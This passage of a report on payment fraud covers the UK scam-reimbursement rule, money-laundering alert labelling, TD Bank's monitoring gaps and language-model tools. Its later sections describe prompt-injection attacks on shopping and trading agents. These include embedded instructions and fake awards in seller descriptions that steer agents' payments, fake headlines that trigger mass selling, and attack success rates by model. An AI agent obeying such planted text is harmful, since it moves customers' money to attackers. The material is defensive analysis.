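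Frontier Economics compared October 2024 to September 2025 with April to December 2023, adjusting for a summer peak in scams. It left out the months in between because firms were already preparing for the rule. To make the two periods comparable, it counted only scams reported within six months. This captured 80% of the reported value in the earlier period but left out many investment scams.

Old investment scams contributed £63 million of the £92 million rise in losses that UK Finance reported for 2025. Losses to purchase and advance fee scams rose by a combined £43 million, but this was partly offset because losses to other types of scam fell. UK Finance argues that figures based on the payment date alone give an incomplete picture.

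Losses rose again in the first half of 2026, by 22% to £316 million, and cases rose 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Advance fee cases more than doubled. Firms returned 65% of the money, compared with the 62% that UK Finance's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025* (2025) reported a year earlier. Many of the newly reported scams probably happened after September 2025, when Frontier Economics' data ended, so losses could have fallen in the rule's first year and then risen.

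The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month before the rule to an average of 34,700 afterwards, but rose again in spring and summer 2025. Most of that increase was in scams involving smaller sums, such as fake sales.

### How much the rule caused

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was a key driver of the fall in losses but can't say how much of the £73 million it caused.

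The best evidence that the rule had an effect is that losses fell most where it created the largest new costs. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some didn't cut theirs at all. In interviews, firms that hadn't followed the voluntary code often said the rule had prompted new investment. One called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" and reported losses about 50% lower than it had forecast.

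Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without the regulator's rule. Firms with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower ones in the next, and firms with weak controls had the easiest improvements left to make. Interviewees may also overstate or understate the rule's effect. The evidence that the rule changed firms' incentives and spending is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused any particular reduction in scams.

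### Movement to payments outside the rule

After several stable years, losses from consumers' international payments rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The timing suggests that scammers moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, and most of Frontier Economics' interviewees believed some had. But these losses are also recorded by claim date, so some of the scams may predate the rule.

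The evidence on cryptocurrency is weaker. Estimated losses from payments to exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but they had been rising since the second quarter of 2023, long before the rule took effect. Wider use of cryptocurrency may account for much of the growth.

The measured benefit could disappear if the rule pushed scams into international payments. Frontier Economics estimates that preventing scams and handling claims cost firms £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The net benefit would be £18 million higher if scams that take longer to report fell at the same rate as the others. But if the rule also caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, the final result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the net benefit is probably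 positive because scams would likely have grown without the rule.

### Who should pay for a scam

Making banks reimburse scam losses increases what they lose when they let a scam through, and so lowers the probability of a scam at which they should hold a payment. Suppose holding an honest £2,000 payment costs £5 in staff time and causes the customer £15 of inconvenience. Taking everyone's losses into account, a hold is worthwhile when the chance of a scam exceeds 20/2,020, or about 1%. A receiving bank that owes nothing has no direct financial reason to hold the payment, however likely a scam is. If it owes half the loss and counts the full cost of a hold, its threshold is 20/1,020, or about 2%.

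But a bank that ignores the customer's inconvenience has a threshold of 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, so it will hold some payments that it should let through. Liability can therefore make a bank more careful, but also too cautious.

Frontier Economics found that extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as cryptocurrency and international transfers, and on riskier customers, such as people who might be vulnerable. Use of Faster Payments kept growing. The PSR had expected delays and other inconvenience to cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year, but the evaluation didn't measure these costs or include them in the net benefit. It also left out the distress that victims avoided.

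Another objection is that customers will take less care if they expect a refund. There is little sign of this so far. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the rule's first 18 months, and the share had not risen. But firms told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that customers were careful. Only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed in January 2025, so carelessness could increase as more people learn about it.

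Banks also object that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. Business Quarter reports that in the first half of 2026, scams that began on online platforms made up 58% of cases and 33% of losses, while those that began on phone networks made up 16% of cases and 33% of losses. These shares are uncertain because victims don't always know where a scam began. The 2025 figures prompted new calls for government action against platforms such as Meta, according to Seers (2026).

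A platform can see the fake advert and perhaps the conversation, while the bank sees the payment. In a test with one major platform, UK Finance found that shared intelligence increased detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention, which would give them a financial reason to act on what they see.

The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) scheduled a December 2026 consultation on changes to the rule, including guidance on how much care customers must take and annual data collection on the platforms that scammers use. The regulator plans to publish its decision in May 2027.

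## Money-laundering alerts, where the true answer is rarely learned

After a scam victim pays, the scammer has to move the money out of reach, often through the accounts of other people, known as money mules. Banks must by law look for this kind of laundering and report it, but they get much less feedback on it than on card fraud, because cardholders eventually dispute payments they didn't make, while a launderer is the bank's own customer and has no reason to complain.

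### From alert to report

Banks' monitoring software usually relies on rules, which the industry calls scenarios. A rule might flag large cash deposits that leave the account within a day. When transactions match a rule, the software raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to close it or pass it to an investigator. If the activity still looks suspicious, a US bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Branch staff can also start the process by reporting a customer.

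US banks normally have 30 days to file a report after detecting suspicious activity, according to Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*. They cite a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes. The report must explain who did what, when, where and how.

Every decision about a money-laundering alert is a judgment. Analysts close an alert when they find an innocent explanation plausible, and the bank files a report when it is suspicious. A police investigation might show whether the bank was right, but banks seldom hear whether a report led to one. They also can't question the customer too directly, because that could warn a launderer. Transactions that match no rule may never be judged.

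Confirmed cases are a small and probably unusual sample of money laundering. *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, a 2025 report by the BIS Innovation Hub, the technology arm of the Bank for International Settlements, cites a Europol estimate that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds.

### How a model learns to imitate reviewers

A bank that trains a model on old alerts often has to use its reviewers' decisions as labels. The model then estimates the probability that a reviewer would escalate an alert, which is

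P(escalated | x) = P(laundering | x) × reviewers' recall + P(honest | x) × reviewers' false-alarm rate

Reviewers' recall and false-alarm rate can both vary with x, the features of the case. Suppose reviewers are good at recognising laundering through cash-heavy shops but have less experience with new accounts that pass money on within minutes. In each group, 10% of alerts involve laundering. Reviewers catch 80% of the launderers using shops and 20% of those using new accounts, and wrongly escalate 5% of honest customers in both groups.

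| | Cash-heavy shops | New pass-through accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Launderers | 100 | 100 |
| Launderers whom reviewers escalate | 80 | 20 |
| Honest customers whom reviewers escalate | 45 | 45 |
| Probability that the model learns | 12.5% | 6.5% |

If the bank automatically closes every alert that scores below 10%, it will miss all 100 launderers with pass-through accounts. The model will still appear perfectly calibrated when tested against past decisions. As with card fraud, reviewers will also stop seeing the cases that could be used to correct the model.

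*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Singapore bank OCBC built to find money mules. Some of its labels come from police orders to seize suspected criminal proceeds, and the rest from the bank's own investigators. To make the training data more realistic, the team added customers whom nobody had reviewed and counted them as honest, so any undetected mules among them were mislabelled.

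Some of the model's features also reflect earlier suspicion, such as payments to people the bank has already reported. These features are useful, but they can bias the model towards finding more of the same networks. The customer's age had the most influence on the score, and older customers generally scored as riskier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment. But the training data would look similar if police or analysts had paid more attention to older customers.

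Police orders are valuable because they come from outside the bank, but they establish only suspicion, not guilt. A bank can also ask a second analyst to review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first decision. This would reveal where the analysts disagree, but not mistakes they both make.

### The 95% false-positive figure

The common claim that 95% of money-laundering alerts are false is best treated as an industry estimate, not a measured rate for banks in general. The BIS Innovation Hub writes that many banks' systems may have false-positive rates that high, citing a 2024 qualitative study of industry views by Oztas and colleagues, but gives no count of alerts to support the number.

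It is also unclear what the false-positive rate measures. The BIS report's glossary defines it as the share of honest cases that a system flags. Elsewhere, the report pairs a false-positive rate of 73% with a precision of 27%, so there the rate is the share of alerts that are wrong. The two measures can be very different because, as with card payments, honest cases far outnumber criminal ones.

Someone also has to decide which alerts were false. If that means alerts that analysts closed, an overworked team could raise the false-alert rate by closing cases too quickly, even if the software didn't change. OCBC's analysts confirmed 61% of the alerts from its old rules, which implies that 39% were false. But those rules targeted likely bad actors such as mules, so the figure doesn't describe all laundering alerts.

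*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) quotes an estimate that anti-financial-crime teams spend about 27% of their hours on false positives. The estimate comes from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for fighting financial crime. This figure and the 95% figure could both be right, because analysts may close most false positives quickly.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to break laws on preventing and reporting laundering. Its US parent also pleaded guilty, and the two agreed to pay nearly $1.9 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN announced a separate $1.3 billion penalty.

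According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), TD's automated monitoring left out 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value between January 2018 and April 2024. The 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions were worth $18.3 trillion and included all domestic ACH transfers, most cheques and transfers between TD accounts.

Most of that money was presumably legitimate. FinCEN says TD wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, and prosecutors say three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

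From at least 2014 to late 2022, TD added no monitoring rules, removed at least nine, and made no substantive changes to the settings of the rest. The few changes it made almost always reduced the number of alerts, and so the cost of reviewing them. Executives wanted budgets to stay flat even as the bank grew.

Some rules were running but didn't suit the payments they monitored. In August 2020, TD added payments through Zelle, an app for sending money to other people, to two rules designed for wire transfers. The rules flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days, but personal customers could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. Prosecutors concluded that the rules covered activity that effectively couldn't happen on Zelle.

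In about 2011, TD switched off several other rules for large cash transactions by businesses, planning to adjust them and turn them back on. They stayed off until late 2022. During that time, a network posing as a jewellery business deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account without triggering an automated alert. Prosecutors estimate that one of the old rules would have produced about 161 alerts on that account.

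A bank can improve a rule that makes mistakes by changing its threshold or retraining a model. That doesn't help with transactions the software never checks:

share of laundering caught = share in monitored transactions × recall among those transactions

If TD's laundering had been spread evenly across transactions by value, even a perfect detector would have caught only 26% of it. The real share could be lower if launderers sought out unmonitored payments. Switching off a rule can make the fraud team's precision and workload look better, because the rule no longer raises false alerts. Banks therefore need to measure how much of each type of payment they monitor, as well as how accurate their alerts are.

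A bank can look for missed cases by reviewing transactions just below a rule's threshold. If analysts find many that the bank should have reported, it can lower the threshold. From 2018 to 2022, TD tested only one of about 40 rules this way. Even regular testing wouldn't have found laundering in payments that no rule covered.

### What staff and launderers noticed

TD's staff noticed much of the suspicious activity that the software missed. In August 2020, one branch manager wrote to another about a customer known as David, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." In February 2021, after David's network bought more than $1 million of bank cheques with cash in one day, an employee asked how this wasn't money laundering. A colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

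Some branch employees did send reports to the bank's financial crime team, but the team was understaffed and had a backlog. From August 2020, the team could tell branches to stop reporting certain customers unless their activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with what those customers were doing.

David, whose real name is Da Ying Sze, had tried many financial institutions and found TD by far the most permissive. His network moved about $474 million through TD's branches, and he gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. When TD eventually filed suspicious activity reports on the network, it left him out and reported only about 70% of the network's suspicious activity.

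Another network used TD debit cards to withdraw money from cash machines in Colombia. In September 2019, TD executives acknowledged that other banks' safeguards were pushing this activity to TD, much as better fraud detection can move fraudsters to a competitor. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

Accurate suspicion didn't always lead to action, either. From 2018 to 2021, TD took almost four months on average to close an account after deciding to do so. Customers moved another $5.16 billion in the meantime.

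### Project Hertha

When a laundering network uses accounts at several banks, each bank sees only part of it. Project Hertha, run by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested whether the operator of a payment system could help by looking for patterns across the banks.

The researchers created artificial records for 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary UK banks, with 308 million transactions over a year. They added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and experts' advice. About 1% of accounts in the training data were illicit. Unlike a real bank, the researchers knew whether each account was illicit.

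The simulated banks had full data on their own customers' accounts and payments. The payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, with codes in place of names. The researchers trained models on seven types of scheme using nine months of data, then tested them on the last three months. They kept the other three types out of training to see whether the models could find new patterns. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

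| Illicit accounts found | Bank alone | Payment system alone | Bank using the payment system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known patterns | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The banks did better than the payment system when each worked alone, but they did best when they included its score in their own models. They then found 12% more illicit accounts overall (five percentage points) and 26% more among new patterns (eight points). Sharing helped most with complex schemes involving many accounts at different banks.

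About half the alerts would still have been false, since the models flagged roughly as many accounts as were illicit. The payment system could reduce that share to 5% by flagging only its 500 riskiest accounts, but it would then miss many more launderers.

Anomaly detection models, which flag unusual activity without learning from labelled examples, found only 5% of accounts involved in new patterns, compared with 31% for the payment system's trained model. A bank without reliable labels therefore can't expect anomaly detection to make up for the lack of them.

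The new patterns partly resembled the training data, since one had the same network shape as a scheme in it and some shared warning signs such as large cash deposits. The simulated launderers also didn't change their methods in response to detection. The project left out business accounts, so it couldn't test a case like the fake jewellery business at TD.

A real version would need banks to report to the payment system what happened to the accounts it flagged. That feedback would often be an investigator's opinion, whereas the simulation had known answers. The reported gains could shrink if banks' investigators repeatedly missed the same kinds of laundering. The BIS listed the work as ongoing in June 2025, with the Central Bank of Chile as another partner.

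### Language models that triage alerts

Banks are now testing language models that read an alert, gather evidence and recommend what to do. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compares several versions with older methods, mainly on synthetic alerts modelled on data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. The best system gives a language model account records, policy documents and similar past cases. It then changes or removes some of the evidence to check whether the recommendation and explanation change as they should.

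| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 18% | 78% |
| Decision trees | 42% | 66% |
| Neural network for transaction networks | 46% | 71% |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% |
| Language model with evidence and checks | 53% | 75% |

The language model was worse than decision trees until it had the extra evidence. The full system then narrowly beat the best conventional method, though 47% of the alerts it escalated were false and it missed a quarter of the suspicious ones. Compared with the language model alone, it cut the rate of numerical errors from 11% to 3% and the rate of invented policy claims from 14% to 2%.

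The test treated the dataset's labels as correct. If those labels reflect which alerts the original bank's staff considered suspicious, the results measure agreement with the staff's judgment. The experimental setup describes the language models by type instead of naming them, which makes the results harder to apply to a particular product.

*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight language models on simulated transactions, where it was known which ones were illicit. On one dataset, where 0.12% of transactions were illicit, the models' precision was about the same as if they had flagged everything. Their recall was often close to 100%, but only because they flagged nearly everything.

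A serious flaw in the prompts makes this a poor test of the models' ability. The prompts described a network of payments but didn't say which transaction to judge, and in 324 of 3,753 cases the transaction wasn't in the description. A human analyst couldn't have answered reliably either. The researchers released corrected prompts but hadn't tested language models on them.

The experiment did show that a convincing explanation isn't enough to establish that a verdict is correct. In a sample of 1,000 answers, automated checks for expected wording passed 84.5% of the explanations for correct verdicts and 56.2% of those for incorrect ones.

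Blockchain cases allow a different kind of test because researchers can follow the transactions in a real incident. *AMLBench* (2026) gives an agent some initial clues and lets it choose which transactions to look up next. This tests whether the agent can trace money from a lead, which is easier than finding the suspicious account among millions.

### Analysts' verdicts at OCBC

The strongest evidence from live use comes from OCBC. A set of decision trees there scores customers, and a language model explains the ten features that most influenced each score but doesn't choose the alerts. In the first month, analysts confirmed 89% of alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269.

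This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Analysts also saw the model's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree with the model. OCBC could test this by hiding the score and explanation for a random sample of alerts. The results show that analysts found more cases they considered genuine, but not how many of those customers were actually mules.

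Zhang and colleagues had evaluators check explanations for 20 alerts in which analysts had confirmed a mule. The model OCBC chose received 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy. One common error across the three models tested was exaggerating how much a feature had affected the alert's score, sometimes by a factor of ten. Using only confirmed alerts left out the most revealing cases, in which an explanation might persuade an analyst to suspect an honest customer.

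### Drafting suspicious activity reports

Naik and colleagues tested a system in which several language-model agents gather evidence, draft a suspicious activity report and check the draft. They had earlier asked language models to write reports directly, but the models invented transactions and interactions in complex cases. Correcting those drafts used up the time saved.

Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the new system's drafts, giving them an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues reported the efficiency rating as a 61% time saving, but that figure is only 3.06 divided by 5. By the same calculation, the lowest possible rating of 1 would count as a 20% saving.

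A proper test would time investigators writing comparable reports with and without the system, including the time they spend fixing mistakes, and would check the facts in the finished reports. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) found that current offline evaluations largely leave out tests with people and tests against criminals who try to mislead the system.

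## Language-model agents that buy, pay and trade

At OCBC, a language model explains an alert, but a person decides what to do about the customer. A shopping or trading agent, by contrast, makes decisions that move money directly. Like a fraud model, it has incomplete information. Much of what it reads comes from sellers, advertisers and strangers, some of whom gain if it chooses badly.

### The agent loop

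When a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for less than £100, the agent's language model reads the request and plans a first step, such as searching for the shoes. It then calls a tool, which is ordinary software that runs the search and returns the results as text. The model reads the results, plans the next step and calls another tool, perhaps to open a shop's page, message a seller or pay. This continues until the model's output marks the job as finished.

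A mistake by an agent that can buy, pay or trade is more serious than one by a system that only gives advice. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction changes who owns what.

### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes on different steps are independent, then

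P(all *n* steps are right) = *p*ⁿ

At 99% per step, an agent completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. At 99.9%, the figure is 95%.

The formula underestimates the chance of success when agents repair their mistakes. An agent that puts the wrong size in the basket can notice at the checkout and go back. If it catches and fixes 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of a good result after 50 steps rises to about 90%. Repair only works before a step that can't be undone, so checks are most valuable just before payment.

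Mistakes may also cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands 1% of requests and gets every step of those jobs wrong, but makes no other errors. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of jobs rather than the 61% expected if errors were independent. A firm therefore needs to test whole jobs, because the success rate per step doesn't determine the success rate per job.

None of these calculations applies when someone is causing the mistakes on purpose.

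### When text acts as an instruction

Conventional software keeps its program separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives the customer's request, the developer's rules and the seller's web page as one sequence of text. The model has learned to follow instructions in text, so if a product page contains an instruction to the agent, the model may act on it as though the customer had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

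Developers train models to ignore such sentences and add filters that look for them. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they don't strictly separate instructions from data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that every web page, embedded document and advert an agent loads could carry malicious instructions.

A false statement can influence an agent as effectively as a hidden command. An invented award or a fake news report contains no instructions, so a filter designed to detect instructions will probably miss it.

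### Buying agents in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents choose between sellers in a market built at Microsoft, where language models acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay.

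The researchers measured the customer's benefit as

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 for one that fits gains $22 ($40 − $18). A customer who asked for outdoor seating and pays $18 at a restaurant without it loses $18.

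When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. With an ordinary search, showing 100 results instead of three reduced that benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

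The team then let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and embedded instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 mostly resisted the manipulation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest embedded instructions. Embedded instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulative business.

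All the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the best at resisting manipulation, accepted the first offer every time in some tests. A seller can exploit this bias without lying, by replying faster than its competitors. The harm to the customer depends on how much better the later offers are.

A marketplace might make agents less likely to take the first offer by collecting offers for a fixed time and delivering them together. The strongest models showed little preference for any position in a list of search results, so they might compare offers more fairly when they receive them as a list. The researchers didn't report testing this. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show whether newer agents still take the first offer.

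### Resistance to malicious instructions in 2026

There is much more recent evidence on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to make agents carry out 37 kinds of harmful action. *LivePI* (2026) tested five models with malicious text in places such as emails, documents and links to software repositories. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models, including small and cheap ones.

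| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| *LivePI*, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% |
| | GLM-5 | 27.8% |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% |
| *INFUSE*, October 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% |
| | Average of all 19 models | 19.6% |

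These rates are comparable only within each test. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 faced different attacks, so the 20-fold difference between their rates does not mean that Opus 4.6 is 20 times as vulnerable.

A model with a low attack success rate can still have serious weaknesses. Attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, but they caused 13 of the 37 harmful actions at least once. A page with a 0.5% success rate would hijack about 500 of every 100,000 agents that visited it. A card thief needs another stolen card for each new attempt, whereas a malicious page can be reused at almost no cost.

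An attack that fails to take control of an agent can still stop the agent from completing its task. In *INFUSE*, Haiku 4.5 completed 75% of its tasks when there was no attack, but 53% when the material it read contained one.

Newer models do better on the tests that allow a direct comparison. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, according to The Decoder. No attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be completely solved.

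Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, at least one attack succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards, VentureBeat reports. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost always be enough. The 78.6% rate therefore suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others.

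A bank choosing between models may not be able to compare their resistance to prompt injection. VentureBeat compared safety documents for models available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI published one score for one kind of use, and Google published none.

### Controls missing from trading agents

Trading agents read news and prices, then decide whether to buy, sell or hold. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) started with 127 academic papers and selected 15 that described a complete agent in enough detail to assess. They rated each design on four measures of how it copes with a market shock and on five measures of security.

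No design earned full marks on any shock measure, and 39 of the 60 ratings were the lowest possible. Nine of the 75 security ratings were full marks, each because the design lacked what an attacker would target, such as the ability to place live orders.

No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration. In 2000, a fake press release reduced the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, enough time for about four such decisions. No paper combined a record of where each news item came from with a check against a second source.

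A low rating means that the paper doesn't describe a control, though working versions may still have it. The ratings also involve judgment. A separate assessment by a language model disagreed with the human experts on 53% of them, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single rating.

Seven of the designs had public code, which Wang and Saxena audited with the help of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of 63 ratings, the code's matched the paper's on 39, was better on 21 and was worse on three. About half of the better ratings arose because the released code couldn't place orders, which would no longer be true once someone connected the agent to a brokerage account.

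QuantAgent received all three of the worse ratings. Its paper described a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, a rule that sells a holding once its price falls to a set level, but its code contained neither. None of the seven releases had code outside the language model that enforced a stop-loss or limited the size of a holding. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss was only a value that the model wrote in its report. Two releases ran code written by the model on the user's computer without isolating it from the rest of the system.

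### Fake headlines and simulated crashes

Wang and Saxena next tested how three 2026 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, would trade 300 shares. Each model responded three times to each of 108 market situations. Half the situations included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

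The models also received historical hoaxes. All three sold everything after reading the fake Emulex press release. After a false 2013 tweet about an attack on the White House, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna almost always held and usually wrote that the news needed confirmation.

When the tweet included Barack Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and often identified the tweet as the 2013 hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It apparently relied on its memory of the old hoax rather than assessing whether the claim was credible, and that memory would not help against a new hoax. The test didn't include GPT-6 Sol, the newer model that TradingAgents now uses by default.

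The researchers then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for a thinly traded stock. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. The fake headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. The agents sold within one four-minute cycle, faster than other traders could buy the shares.

The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. The second column of results covers steady selling by a large investor, and the third covers a crash like the one in US markets in May 2010.

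| Controls | Fake headline | Large seller | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic ten-minute freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source stops agents from reacting to a fake headline but doesn't help when they are reacting to prices. The freeze works in all three cases because it responds to a sudden price fall without calling the model. However, it also halted agents when the market was calm, an average of 0.6 times an hour for the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for the Gemini agents.

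The loss limit in this test stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A conventional stop-loss at the same level, which forces a sale, had far worse results. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks because each forced sale pushed other agents past their own limits. When the DeepSeek agents decided faster, every 60 seconds, they deepened the outside crash to 35.9%.

A real market has many more kinds of trader, and its investors don't all hold the same stock. The number of agents needed to cause a crash therefore applies only to this simulated market. The comparison between controls is more useful because each control faced the same shocks.

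### Shopping and banking agents in 2026

People already use these agents. Robinhood, a US brokerage, reported more than 150,000 accounts for agentic trading by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, according to FStech's *Banks, bots and buying*. OpenAI has since scaled it back, and purchases now happen in merchants' own apps, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*.

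Online retailers believe that agents are buying from them, according to a survey of 100 of their finance and risk managers in the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Far fewer of the managers felt they had the guidance they needed. At the retailer John Lewis, agents accounted for 2.5% of searches in September 2026, up from 0.3% a year earlier, but this figure doesn't show how many purchases they made.

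Many customers still want to make the final decision. Only one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own, according to Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control*. In a May 2026 poll for Visa, 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments. Both companies sell services meant to increase that trust.

Six banks warned in September 2026 that shopping agents were developing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. The banks were NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Their customers feared that an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and didn't know who would help them if that happened.

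The banks singled out agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want agents to disclose their involvement in a transaction and explain more about how they make decisions. Banks have a commercial interest in how people pay, but handing over a full card number is still a risk.

Some agents have accessed bank accounts without the bank's agreement. US banks have detected personal AI agents operating inside customers' accounts (CBS News, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026), and Hale describes these agents as unvetted (*US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, 2026). An agent that logs in with a customer's password may be able to do anything the customer can do online.

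### When the customer is software

Fraud systems learn from how people behave, and can use their typing rhythm, pauses between pages, usual device and usual time of day. An agent may have none of these habits, or may show the same ones for every customer who uses the same product. Two industry leaders said at a conference that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

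Software logins can become much weaker evidence of fraud once honest customers use agents. Suppose 1 login in 1,000 is fraudulent, and software carries out 90% of fraudulent logins but only 1% of honest ones. Software is then 90 times as common among fraudulent logins as among honest ones, and a software login has an 8.3% chance of being fraudulent. If agents later carry out 20% of honest logins, the ratio falls to 4.5 and the probability to 0.45%. A bank that blocks logins with a fraud probability above 5% should block software logins in the first case but allow them in the second. If it doesn't update its model, it will block a fifth of its honest logins.

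New information from agents could replace some of what banks lose. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to let merchants and agents communicate securely during a purchase, and the disclosure rule that the six banks want would let banks distinguish declared agents from unknown software. The amount, the payee and the receiving account's history also remain useful.

Proof of an agent's identity doesn't show that its latest decision served the customer. A hijacked agent uses the right account and credentials, much like a victim of an authorised push payment scam, so the bank sees a genuine agent making a payment it has permission to make.

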